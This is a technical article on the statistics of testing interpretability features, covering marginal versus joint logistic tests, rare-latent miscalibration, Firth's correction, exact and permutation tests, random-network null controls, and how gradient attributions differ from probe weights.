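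Roquain and Verzelen also offer a check for a particular dataset. Given an upper limit on the number of real effects, they construct a confidence region for the null distribution. The analyst then repeats Benjamini–Hochberg with each normal null in the region. If the discoveries barely change, they don't depend on the exact estimate of the null. If any null in the region yields no discoveries, Roquain and Verzelen recommend making none.

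## Does testing one feature at a time avoid the problem?

Testing each latent in its own regression removes the inflation that comes from joint fitting. Each regression has only two weights, an intercept and a slope, so κ is about 0.0005 with 4,096 sentences. Testing many latents still lowers the Bonferroni cutoff, but this inflates the false positive rate by a factor of only roughly $m^\kappa$, which is about 1.005 for $m = 32{,}768$ latents.

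Marginal tests also avoid the problem of a wrong curve. If a latent is unrelated to the label, the probability of a positive label is the same at every value of the latent, and a logistic regression with a slope of zero describes this exactly. But correlated tokens from the same prompt distort the p-values as much as before.

Testing one latent at a time has two drawbacks. The hypothesis is different, and the accuracy of the chi-square approximation now depends on how many sentences activate the latent.

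### Two correlated latents

Suppose latents A and B are each on in half of the 4,096 sentences and agree in three quarters of them, which gives them a correlation of 0.5. Only A matters for the label once both are known:

| | Sentences | Share positive |
|---|---|---|
| A on, B on | 1,536 | 60% |
| A on, B off | 512 | 60% |
| A off, B on | 512 | 40% |
| A off, B off | 1,536 | 40% |

Sentences are positive 55% of the time when B is on and 45% of the time when it is off. If the data match these shares exactly, the tests give the following values of 2Λ.

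| | Marginal test | Joint test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 165 | 124 |
| B | 41 | 0 |

B's marginal p-value is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is a true positive, because B does predict the label. It becomes an error only if the analyst reads it as evidence that B helps predict the label once A is known. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) warn in *Panning for Gold* that marginal p-values are in general invalid for that claim.

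More data makes the two answers diverge further. In this example, B's marginal statistic is about $0.04\,r^2n$, where *r* is its correlation with A. With a million sentences, a latent would typically pass the Bonferroni cutoff for 32,768 tests if its correlation with A exceeded 0.024. Similarly, Sesia, Sabatti and Candès (2019), in *Rejoinder*, expect that samples in genetics will soon be large enough to reject the marginal null for every variant in the genome, which they call "an utterly uninteresting result".

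### When to use which

In genetics, as with latents, the right hypothesis to test depends on the research question. In Sesia and colleagues' examples, listing the genes whose activity differs between cancerous and healthy tissue requires marginal tests, while finding which genetic variants contribute to a trait requires joint tests.

Confounding is another reason to prefer joint tests. In an example from Sesia and colleagues, a study of blood lipids samples people from two populations with different diets. Every genetic variant whose frequency differs between the populations is then marginally associated with lipid levels, even if it has no effect on them. Similarly, if horror films get worse reviews, every latent that responds to horror vocabulary will be associated with sentiment. A joint test largely removes this association if the other latents reveal the genre.

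Joint tests are weak when latents are near-duplicates. If two latents are exact copies, neither adds information beyond the other, however well they predict the label. At a correlation of 0.99, the variance of each estimated weight is about 50 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Sesia and colleagues argue that no method can tell such latents apart, and recommend testing whether the pair together adds information beyond the remaining features.

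Either test can be more powerful. Candès and colleagues point out that a marginal test can be less powerful even when the features are independent and the two hypotheses coincide. The marginal test treats the influence of every other latent as noise. For a weak effect among independent Gaussian features with γ² = 5, this reduces power as much as discarding about 44% of the examples, compared with 29% for a correctly calibrated joint test at κ = 0.2. If the other latents have no relation to the label, the marginal test loses no power, while the joint test loses as much as it would from discarding roughly a fraction κ of the examples.

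Some analysts use marginal tests only to make a shortlist. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) says that the marginal estimate targets "the wrong object" but that its size is useful for screening. *Sure independence screening in generalized linear models with NP-dimensionality* (2009) proves that such a shortlist contains every relevant feature with probability approaching 1, if each has a large enough marginal signal. A latent that matters only by correcting another, like the sentence-length latent described earlier, has no marginal signal and drops out. Joint tests on the shortlist also need new sentences, because the labels on the first set were used to choose the latents.

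### A latent that fires on 17 prompts

A latent fires on a prompt if it is active there. Suppose one latent fires on 17 of the 4,096 sentences, half of which are positive, and all 17 are positive. The fit without the latent gives each of them a probability of one half, and the fit with it gives them a probability of one. The other 4,079 sentences contribute almost nothing, so

$$2\Lambda\approx 2\times17\times\log2\approx23.6.$$

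The chi-square p-value is 1.2 in a million. The Bonferroni cutoff for 32,768 tests at the 5% level is 1.5 in a million, so the latent counts as significant.

We can also calculate the p-value exactly. If the latent is unrelated to the label, its 17 sentences are a random draw from the 4,096. With $N_1$ positive and $N_0$ negative sentences, the probability that *x* of *k* firings are positive is

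$$\Pr(x)=\binom{N_1}{x}\binom{N_0}{k-x}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Fisher's exact test adds up this probability over every outcome that is no more likely than the observed one. Here there are two such outcomes, all 17 positive or all 17 negative, so the p-value is about $2\times2^{-17}$, or 15 in a million. That is ten times the threshold, so the latent fails. A latent that fires only on positives needs at least 21 firings to pass.

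The chi-square p-value is almost 13 times too small here. When all *k* firings are positive, it is approximately $2^{-k}/\sqrt{\pi k\log 2}$, while the exact value is $2\times2^{-k}$. The error comes from having only a few coin flips to count. Balanced classes don't help with this, though they do remove the skewness that usually makes normal approximations inaccurate.

The next table shows how the error at the Bonferroni cutoff depends on the number of firings, for a balanced dataset so large that each firing is effectively a fair coin flip.

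| Firings | Least extreme split that passes the chi-square test | False positive rate, relative to the intended rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | none | 0 |
| 17 | 17 to 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 to 0 | 1.2 |
| 23 | 22 to 1 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 42 to 8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 74 to 26 | 1.1 |

The rate jumps around because the number of positives must be a whole number, but it settles near 1 as the number of firings grows. The total number of sentences has almost no effect, so adding a million sentences on which the latent doesn't fire would barely change its p-value.

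Geneticists face the same problem with rare variants, which only a few people in a study carry. In *The effect of rare variants on inflation of the test statistics*, Pirie, Wood and colleagues (2015) simulated variants unrelated to disease in samples where half the people were cases. Calibration depended on the number of carriers and hardly changed when they doubled the sample from 5,000 to 10,000. A further simulation with 7,047 people gave these average test statistics (the correct average is 1):

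| Carriers | LRT | Wald | Score test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 1.27 | 0.34 | 1.01 |
| 20 or more | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The score test divides the squared score statistic by its variance under the null hypothesis. This gives the test statistic the correct mean, but the tail of its distribution can still be wrong.

Pirie and colleagues also looked at the median LRT statistic, which geneticists use to check for hidden population structure. For the rarest group, it was 3.05 times its expected value. A single carrier produces this ratio, because 2Λ is then 2 log 2 = 1.39 whichever class the carrier belongs to, and the chi-square median is about 0.455. They recommend leaving out variants with fewer than 20 carriers when estimating inflation. The same precaution makes sense when estimating an empirical null from thousands of latents.

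Firings should be counted by prompt, not by token. If the 17 firings were tokens from only three prompts, all positive, the exact p-value would be 0.25.

### Why the Wald statistic shrinks for the cleanest latents

The Wald test makes the opposite error on such latents, because of the Hauck–Donner effect mentioned earlier. In a large balanced dataset, the estimated weight of a latent with *x* positives in *k* firings is the log odds, and its standard error depends on the same two counts:

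$$\hat\beta=\log\frac{x}{k-x},\qquad \mathrm{SE}^2\approx\frac1x+\frac1{k-x}.$$

As the number of exceptions falls toward zero, the weight grows only logarithmically, while its standard error grows like one over the square root of that number. The table shows this for 30 firings.

| Positives out of 30 | Weight | Standard error | Wald statistic (squared) | LRT statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
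| 25 | 1.61 | 0.49 | 10.8 | 14.6 |
| 27 | 2.20 | 0.61 | 13.0 | 22.1 |
| 28 | 2.64 | 0.73 | 13.0 | 26.9 |
| 29 | 3.37 | 1.02 | 11.0 | 32.8 |
| 30 | infinite | infinite | tends to 0 | 41.6 |

Hauck and Donner's 1977 example has two groups of 100, with 25 successes in the first. As successes in the second group rise from 91 to 99, the squared Wald statistic falls from 66 to 30, while the likelihood-ratio statistic rises from 99 to 142.

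*On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (Yee, 2020) shows that the effect requires a log odds ratio of at least 2 in a two-by-two table, or about 2.40 if the baseline probability is known to be one half. A rare latent in a balanced dataset is close to the second case, so its Wald statistic starts to fall once more than about 11 in 12 firings are positive. The squared statistic peaks there at about 0.44 per firing, so a latent with fewer than about 50 firings cannot reach the Bonferroni cutoff of 23.1, however many of those firings are positive.

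When a feature has a perfect record, software prints large finite numbers in place of infinities. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted a logistic model to basketball results in which the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. R's standard routine gave the 76ers a weight of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning. The Wald p-value is 0.98, although the Spurs had won 13 of their 17 games. Ranking latents by Wald p-value would likewise put those with perfect records at the bottom.

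For rare latents, comparing the Wald and LRT statistics can help show whether the effect is present. Yee derives a rule that, in models with one parameter, the ratio of the squared Wald statistic to the LRT statistic is below roughly 3/5 when the effect is present. In the table above, the ratio falls from 0.74 at 25 positives to 0.59 at 27 and 0.48 at 28, and the Wald statistic peaks between 27 and 28.

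Yee recommends the LRT for any weight that shows the effect. If the analyst also needs a standard error, Yee suggests evaluating it at the null value of the weight, which stops the decline. For rare latents, though, the resulting statistic is too large. With 29 positives out of 30, its square is 85, compared with 33 for the LRT.

### Firth's correction

David Firth proposed a penalty in 1993 that keeps the weights finite. The analyst maximises

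$$\ell(\beta)+\tfrac12\log\det\left(X^\top W(\beta)X\right),$$

where W(β) is the diagonal matrix of the values π(1 − π). The determinant measures the information in the data. It is largest when every probability is one half and falls to zero as the weights become infinite. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the maximum is always finite if no feature is a linear combination of the others, even when the classes are separable.

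For one on-off latent, the penalty is half the log of a determinant proportional to $\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\,\pi_0(1-\pi_0)$, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities of a positive label with the latent on and off. Including it is equivalent to adding half a positive and half a negative sentence to each of the two groups, latent on and latent off. The latent with 17 positives out of 17 then has an estimated probability of 17.5/18, or 97%, and a weight of about 3.56.

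The correction also changes the likelihood-ratio test, which now compares penalised log-likelihoods and keeps the same penalty in both fits:

$$2\left[17.5\log\frac{17.5}{9}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{9}\right]\approx20.4.$$

The next table compares the possible p-values for this latent. Only values up to 1.5 in a million pass the Bonferroni cutoff.

| Test | Statistic | p-value, per million |
|---|---|---|
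| LRT | 23.6 | 1.2 |
| Firth's LRT | 20.4 | 6 |
| Fisher's exact test | none | 15 |
| Score test | 17.0 | 37 |
| Wald test with Firth's estimate | 5.8 | 16,000 |
| Ordinary Wald test | near 0 | near 1,000,000 |

Firth's LRT reaches the right decision, although its p-value is still less than half the exact one. The penalty does little to improve the Wald test. Kosmidis and Firth identify a related problem with Wald intervals. The data allow only finitely many estimates, so some true weights are too large for any interval to cover. With 17 firings, no 95% interval extends beyond about 6.4.

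Firth's method is common in genetics. *Firth logistic regression for rare variant association tests* (Wang, 2014) recommends it as a simple way to correct the miscalibration of standard tests. *Scalable and Robust Regression Methods for Phenome-Wide Association Analysis* reports that the penalised LRT is well calibrated for rare variants in unbalanced data, but slow because it requires a full fit for each variant. Using it only where it could matter saves time. *Exome sequencing and analysis of 44,028 British South Asians*, for example, applies the correction only to associations with p-values below 0.01, and skips single-variant tests when the rarer form of the gene appears fewer than five times.

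The evidence is less reassuring for very small p-values. *Identification of low frequency and rare variants for hypertension using sparse-data methods* includes a simulation for a variant with 87 carriers. The p-values were close to uniform except at the smallest values, where all the tests, including the penalised LRT, seemed to reject too often. The simulation used only 200 sets of simulated labels, which is too few to measure how large the error is at a Bonferroni cutoff.

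### What exact tests can and can't do

Fisher's test is valid for any number of firings if the sentences are independent, but it is often conservative because the counts are whole numbers. For example, a latent with five firings in a balanced dataset can't have a p-value below 0.06. Since no latent with fewer than 21 firings can pass the cutoff for 32,768 tests, the analyst may as well exclude those latents in advance. Excluding them leaves the remaining tests valid because firing counts don't involve the labels, and Bonferroni then divides by a smaller number. If 10,000 latents remain, the cutoff rises to 5 in a million.

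The minimum number of firings depends on the balance of the classes. *Rare variant contribution to human disease in 281,104 UK Biobank exomes* uses Fisher's test for diseases and other binary traits in a scan of 118.8 billion tests. Its p-value cutoff is 2 in a billion, and it includes variants that as few as six people carry. If one person in a thousand has a disease and all six carriers have it, the p-value is far below the cutoff. In balanced sentiment data, six positives out of six have a p-value of 0.03, and a latent would need at least 30 firings, all in one class, to reach the same cutoff.

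An exact analysis also shows more clearly than Firth's how uncertain the size of the effect is. For 17 positives out of 17, the exact 95% confidence interval for the weight runs from 1.42 to infinity. The data support the claim that at least 80% of the latent's firings are positive, but set no upper limit below 100%. Lewis and Battey prove in *On inference in high-dimensional logistic regression models with separated data* that every exact confidence set for separable data must be unbounded for at least one weight, so finite intervals for all the weights require further assumptions or more data.

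David Cox extended exact inference to joint logistic regression. To test one latent, the analyst considers only the label assignments that keep every other feature's sum over the positive sentences unchanged. If the only other feature is the intercept, this fixes the number of positive sentences and gives Fisher's test. With many real-valued latents, usually only the observed assignment qualifies, so the p-value is 1. Lewis and Battey also prove that if the other latents completely separate the classes, this analysis can never reject any hypothesis about the tested latent's weight. Firth's penalty still gives an estimate in that case, but they note that it has no theoretical guarantees when p grows with n.

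Fisher's test also discards how strongly a latent fires, and the analyst has to choose the threshold between "on" and "off" without looking at the labels. A permutation test can keep the magnitudes. The analyst shuffles the labels many times and recomputes the statistic for every latent after each shuffle. Recording the largest statistic across latents in each shuffle also accounts for the number of latents tested.

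Magnitudes can make a latent rarer than it looks. With balanced classes, a rough equivalent of the number of firings is

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i x_i^4},$$

where $x_i$ is the latent's value on sentence *i*. For an on-off latent this equals *k*. If a latent has the value 1 on 99 sentences and 10 on one more, it is about 3.9. That single sentence dominates the statistic, and the chi-square approximation is about as unreliable as for a latent with four firings.

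## What do probing and attribution studies test in practice?

Most studies of model internals rank latents by how strongly they are associated with a label and keep the top ones, rather than using the tests described so far. Then they check on held-out data how well those latents predict the label, or how much intervening on them changes the network's output. Few report a p-value for each latent. None of the recent studies described below tests latents with a likelihood-ratio test in an unpenalised joint regression, so an inflated chi-square is a smaller risk for them than a null hypothesis that doesn't match the claim, or choosing and testing latents on the same examples.

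### How studies select latents

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 two-class datasets, using up to 1,024 training examples per dataset and autoencoders with 16,000 to a million latents. They compared each latent's average value in the two classes and kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences. They then fitted a logistic regression on those latents with an L1 penalty, as in the lasso. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. They give no p-values for individual latents.

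With 128 latents and 1,024 examples, κ is 1/8. The penalty matters more for Kantamneni and colleagues' baseline probes, which use the raw activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B. The activations have 3,584 dimensions, so κ is 3.5 and an unpenalised logistic regression has no finite estimate. Kantamneni and colleagues fit one only after reducing the activations' dimension with principal component analysis.

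Other studies follow the same pattern. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) screens latents by the difference in class means and then fits L1-penalised logistic regressions. It ranks latents by their median position across several fits, because the weights are biased and depend on how many latents the regression includes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) takes the 500 latents with the largest positive weights in a penalised logistic regression. It then keeps only those whose F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on a separate validation set exceeds, by a fixed margin, the score from labelling everything positive. This margin is a threshold on effect size, so it doesn't control how often useless latents pass.

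Social scientists use a related pipeline to generate hypotheses from text. The lasso or a similar method selects latents that predict an outcome, and a language model describes each one. *Position* reports that this yields more statistically significant hypotheses than the baselines, but each hypothesis is a concept stated in words, not a latent's weight. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to account for variables the researcher already knows about, which brings it closer to a joint test. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues for following such searches with tests designed for many hypotheses.

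*Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) comes closest to a joint logistic test. It uses adjusted odds ratios, which are the exponentials of the coefficients in a logistic regression with several predictors.

Some studies use formal error rates or significance cutoffs. Enkhbayar controlled the false discovery rate with knockoffs. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to importance scores from a ridge regression. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applied a z-score cutoff to the effects of ablating latents.

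| Study | Examples (n) | Fitted together (p) | Candidates (m) | Penalty | Rule for keeping a latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | up to 1,024 | 16 or 128 | 16,000 to 1 million | L1 | Largest difference in class means |
| Guo and colleagues | 7,063 | 329 to 679 | 329 to 679 in each of 11 tasks | Ridge | Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% within each task |
| *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* | a held-out 20% of the text | 1 | 600 | None | z-score above 1.96, uncorrected |

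In the study by Guo and colleagues, κ is between 0.05 and 0.10. Their outcome is a continuous log-probability, so the regression is linear and the logistic factor a(κ) doesn't apply. Their p-values come from the normal distribution. An importance score can't be negative, so the null value of zero is at the edge of its range, where ordinary normal theory fails. Their software adjusts the standard errors for this. Running Benjamini–Hochberg separately in 11 tasks gives a weaker guarantee than running it once. If no latent mattered in any task, and the p-values were exact and independent, the probability of at least one false discovery would be 43%.

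### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest null distribution for a probe comes from shuffling the labels and refitting the probe. This tests whether the labels are related to the internals at all. Researchers usually want to claim more, for example that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed part of this gap in 2019 with control tasks. A probe that predicts parts of speech may succeed by memorising which words are usually nouns. Testing it on held-out sentences doesn't reveal this, because common words recur in them. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A probe can only succeed at this task by recognising words and memorising their tags. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus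 its accuracy on the control task. Guo and colleagues summarise this work as separating what a representation encodes from what a probe learns.

Control tasks change the labels but not the network. Researchers can test whether a result depends on the network's training by randomising the weights and keeping the original labels.

### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found brain regions that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because the analysis didn't correct for multiple tests. The paper collects similar results from interpretability research, where saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and some causal methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks with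 random weights.

In a small demonstration in the paper, the researchers randomised all the weights of BERT, a language model, and passed 300 film-review sentences through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and tested whether the principal components of each layer correlated with sentiment. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The researchers note that they deliberately omitted a multiple-testing correction and that these weak correlations would probably not survive one.

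The probe's success is harder to remove with a statistical correction, because a random network still passes on information about its input. Suppose the word "awful" occurs in 10% of negative sentences and 2% of positive ones, and one unit in a random network responds only to that word. In 4,096 balanced sentences, the unit is on in about 205 negative and 41 positive ones. The likelihood-ratio statistic is about 126, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²⁹. A permutation test would also reject the null hypothesis at any significance level its number of permutations allows. Both tests would be right to reject, because the unit does predict sentiment, but their results wouldn't show that the network has learned anything about sentiment.

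The authors propose to test against networks with the same architecture and random weights. The researcher computes a statistic T, such as the probe's accuracy, on the trained network and on B random ones. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If the trained network's statistic were another draw from the same distribution, this p-value would be valid for any B. Computing it also requires no theory about κ, because the random networks have the same number of features and examples. This is useful here because BERT's activations have 768 dimensions and the main sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences, so an unpenalised logistic regression would separate the classes perfectly.

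In that experiment, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment well above chance, but none did significantly better than 100 random networks. The later layers outperformed the random networks by more than the earlier layers did. In the same comparison for parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

A third experiment trained a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The control model kept the trained word embeddings but had randomised later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through the random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained network's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. Most of the probe's success therefore came from information already in the embeddings, and the trained later layers added a smaller amount.

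The test measures what training adds, so a layer that fails it may still contain the information. The paper notes that much of the information about parts of speech, for example, is available from the words themselves and remains after random layers.

It is also hard to apply to individual latents. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or 0.0099 for 100 networks. At the 0.05 level, a Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers needs at least 239 random networks, and one across 32,768 latents needs about 655,000. More fundamentally, a latent has no counterpart in a random network. A researcher could train a new autoencoder on each random network and compare the strongest latent in each, but this wouldn't give a separate null distribution for each latent.

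The paper suggests other nulls, including randomising one block of the network, using partly trained versions, and rotating the activations at random. The null has to fit the claim. For example, a random rotation can test a claim about individual neurons because it mixes them together, but it is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe on all the activations, because a probe with its weights rotated to match makes the same predictions.

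### Features that pass the null test and still mislead

A latent that predicts the label only in the trained network may still be unrelated to the concept of interest. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished text written by ChatGPT from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. In their dataset, the AI-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Another latent identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78, but it responded to strings of numbers.

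*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measured how often association indicates function. The researchers trained autoencoders on four layers of two Pythia models, using 60% of the data for training, 20% for interpreting the latents and 20% for testing them. They assigned each latent the next token that was most over-represented when it fired. A latent qualified only if it fired on that token more than four times as often as the token's overall frequency would predict. None of 16 artificial null features, such as random directions and scrambled latents, qualified.

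The authors then ablated the 150 most enriched latents in each layer. If a latent is specific to a concept C, removing it should increase the model's prediction loss more where C occurs than elsewhere:

$$S=\frac{\Delta L_C-\Delta L_{\text{not }C}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}.$$

They counted a latent as supported if S exceeded 1.96 and the loss on C rose. They computed the standard error from one contrast per text sequence, which avoids treating tokens from the same sequence as independent.

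Of the 405 latents that could be paired with an equally active control latent, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The lack of a multiple-testing correction hardly affects this result. With exact p-values, about 10 of 405 latents with no specific effect would pass a one-sided cutoff of 1.96, and roughly 180 passed. Enrichment is therefore informative, but more than half of the strongly enriched latents had no detectable specific effect. Some of these may have effects too small for the test to detect. The share that passed varied from 24% to 58% between layers.

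### Why an attribution is not a regression weight

Let H be the network's activations on a prompt, F(H) the output of interest and Δ(H) the change that the researcher makes, such as an ablation. Guo and colleagues define the attribution as

$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb E\left[\Delta(H)^\top\nabla F(H)\right].$$

The gradient ∇F measures how sensitive the output is to each activation. Multiplying it by the change in an activation gives a first-order prediction of the effect on the output, and averaging over prompts gives the attribution. A regression weight instead describes how the output varies with the activation across ordinary prompts, without intervention.

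The two can differ even in networks with one or two activations. The first five columns of this table follow examples from Guo and colleagues, with the two values of each single activation equally likely. The last column is the effect of actually making the change.

| Activation | Output | Change | Regression predicts | Attribution | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* is −1 or 1 | *x*³ | Small increase, per unit | 1 | 3 | 3 |
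| *x*₁ and *x*₂ always equal | *x*₂ | Increase *x*₁ only, per unit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *x* is 0 or 2 | *x*²/4 | Set *x* to zero | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the top row, the regression fits a straight line between the two observed points, but the output is much steeper at those points than between them. In the middle row, the regression on *x*₁ attributes the effect of *x*₂ to *x*₁, a common problem with correlated features.

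In the bottom row, the regression is right, but the attribution is twice as large as it should be because it extends the slope at *x* = 2 all the way down to zero. The attribution also differs from the regression because the size of the change and the sensitivity of the output vary together across prompts. Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between a linear probe's prediction and an attribution always splits into three parts: curvature across prompts, correlation with other activations, and covariance between the change and the gradient.

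More labelled prompts don't necessarily close the gap. Suppose the activations never vary in some direction across the prompts. We could add to F any linear function that changes only in that direction and is zero on the observed activations. The outputs on these prompts, and every correlation, probe weight and p-value, would stay the same, but an intervention in that direction could have an effect of any size and either sign. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. In their evaluation, which compares small groups of prompts with the same answer and length, more than 99.9% of a typical steering change lies outside the directions in which the observed activations vary.

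Computing the gradient resolves this, because it uses the network itself and not just its recorded activations and outputs.

### How often gradients and probes predict the right effect

Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, with one autoencoder for each. Their 11 tasks included recalling capitals, adding numbers and completing antonyms. They split 8,828 prompts at random and used 7,063 to select latents. They removed ten duplicates from the rest and evaluated the results on the remaining 1,755. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer.

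One example shows how ranking latents by selection score can fail. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked latent for this task raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403. The example was chosen after the overall results were known, by a rule that favoured such cases, so it illustrates the failure but does not show how often it happens.

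In the main comparison, they ablated each selected latent on its own and checked whether the gradient and the probe had predicted the direction of the change. The last column below comes from a separate count they report, which covers the selected pairs for which both the probe's prediction and the attribution are non-negligible.

| Model | Selected latent–task pairs | Gradient has the right sign | Probe has the right sign | Probe agrees with the attribution's sign |
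|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50 | 92% | 21% | 13 of 24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 244 | 91% | 22% | 81 of 107 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 481 | 93% | 17% | 106 of 180 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 97% | 35% | 17 of 20 |

The gradients were right in 91–97% of cases and the probes in only 17–35%, which is worse than guessing. The probes did badly mainly because they read only the last token of the prompt. If a latent isn't active there, the probe predicts no change, which counts as wrong. Among the pairs in the last column, the probe agrees with the attribution about two thirds of the time.

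A probe that reads the average over all tokens is a fairer comparison. It almost never predicts exactly zero, but its sign still disagreed with the attribution for 16–54% of latents, depending on the model and the version of the probe. Noise in the probe weights explains part of this disagreement. When the weight and the attribution for a small steering change were both significantly different from zero, they had opposite signs in 27 of 141 pairs. Real reversals therefore occur, but at a much lower rate than the headline figures.

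Guo and colleagues also steered the network by adding a small multiple of a latent's direction to the activations. They chose 380 latent–task pairs with large probe weights, and in every pair the attribution was closer to the measured effect than the probe weight was. The typical probe weight was 130 to 400 times too large. The attribution is almost guaranteed to succeed for small changes, because a gradient is defined as the effect of a very small change. When they added five times the latent's largest observed activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for most of the latents that Benjamini–Hochberg had selected.

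The last comparison tested ways of choosing latents for an intervention. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than the sets from the Benjamini–Hochberg selection in 23 of the 28, but the confidence interval for the average advantage included zero. This comparison was designed after the main results had been seen.

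### Testing an average attribution

A researcher can attach a p-value to an attribution without fitting a regression. Let $A_{ij}$ be the attribution of latent *j* on prompt *i*. The obvious test of whether its average is zero uses

$$t_j=\frac{\bar A_j}{s_j/\sqrt n},$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the $A_{ij}$ across the n prompts. No κ appears, because the gradient comes from the network and the researcher estimates no weights. The number of hypotheses, m, matters as much as ever. One backward pass through the network gives the attributions of every latent at every position, so a search over 32,768 latents at ten positions involves 327,680 tests.

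The p-value is valid only if the prompts are independent draws from the population that the claim is about, and if the researcher chose the latent and the intervention without looking at these prompts. The average must also be close to normal. For ablations, this depends on how often the latent fires, because its attribution is exactly zero whenever it is off. If the attributions on the *k* prompts where it fires have skewness *s*, the skewness over all n prompts is $s\sqrt{n/k}$. Substituting this into the approximation for t-tests given earlier, the false positive rate at a cutoff of *z* is too high by a factor of about

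$$\cosh\left(\frac{s\,z^3}{3\sqrt k}\right).$$

The total number of prompts cancels out, so testing a latent that fires on 1,000 of a million prompts is as unreliable as testing one on 1,000 prompts in all.

Guo and colleagues account for dependence between prompts by grouping those that share a task, an answer and a length. Their confidence intervals treat the groups as independent, so the relevant sample size is the number of groups, which is as low as one to three for the tasks about capitals. In simulations with sparse latents, their 95% intervals for the average attribution of an ablation covered the true value about 94% of the time, so a test at the 5% level would reject about 6% of true null hypotheses. Their intervals for the curvature term covered the true value only 82–84% of the time, and less often in tasks with few groups. The simulations cover only the 5% level, and a search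 over thousands of latents needs far smaller cutoffs.

A network may use a latent even if the latent's average effect is zero. The effects may be positive on some prompts and negative on others. The network may also have a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Tests that ablate one unit at a time would find no effect for either, because the other still carries the signal, although the output depends entirely on the pair.

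### Choosing and testing on the same examples

Testing latents on the same labels that chose them makes the p-values far too small. Suppose none of 32,768 independent latents is related to sentiment, and the researcher keeps the 512 with the largest class differences in 4,096 balanced sentences. These are the top 1/64, so each has a marginal statistic above 5.8. Their average is 7.6, compared with 1 for an unselected null latent.

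Each selected latent has a correlation of only about 0.04 with the label, but 512 such correlations add up. If $\bar r^2$ is the average squared correlation, a linear probe on these latents labels a share of the same sentences correctly that is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{p\,\bar r^2}{1-\kappa}}\right)=\Phi(1.05)\approx85\%.$$

On new sentences, it would be right half the time. Joint tests don't solve the problem. By the same approximation, t-tests on the 512 weights in a linear regression would reject about 46% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level, compared with 5% if the 512 latents had been chosen in advance.

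Choosing a layer or an autoencoder by its results has a similar but smaller effect. If a researcher tests 12 layers and reports only the best without correction, the false positive rate at the 5% level can reach 46% if the layers are independent. Layers of the same network are strongly correlated, so the true rate would be lower, but still above 5%.

Kantamneni and colleagues addressed this problem in their main comparison by choosing among probing methods on validation data and using the test data only for the final score. They warned that picking the autoencoder with the best test score could create a false advantage. However, they did use average test scores to narrow down which autoencoders to study. The bias is probably small, because they averaged over all 113 datasets and kept autoencoders of three different sizes. It would also favour autoencoders, which still did not outperform the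 baselines overall.

A random split doesn't always produce independent data. For their capitals task, Guo and colleagues combined 51 countries with 20 templates and randomly divided the 1,020 prompts into a selection set and an evaluation set. Nearly every country in the evaluation set therefore also appears in the selection set with different wording, so a latent that happens to respond to one of these countries can pass both selection and evaluation. The results support claims about these countries and templates, but a claim about other countries would need a split by country.

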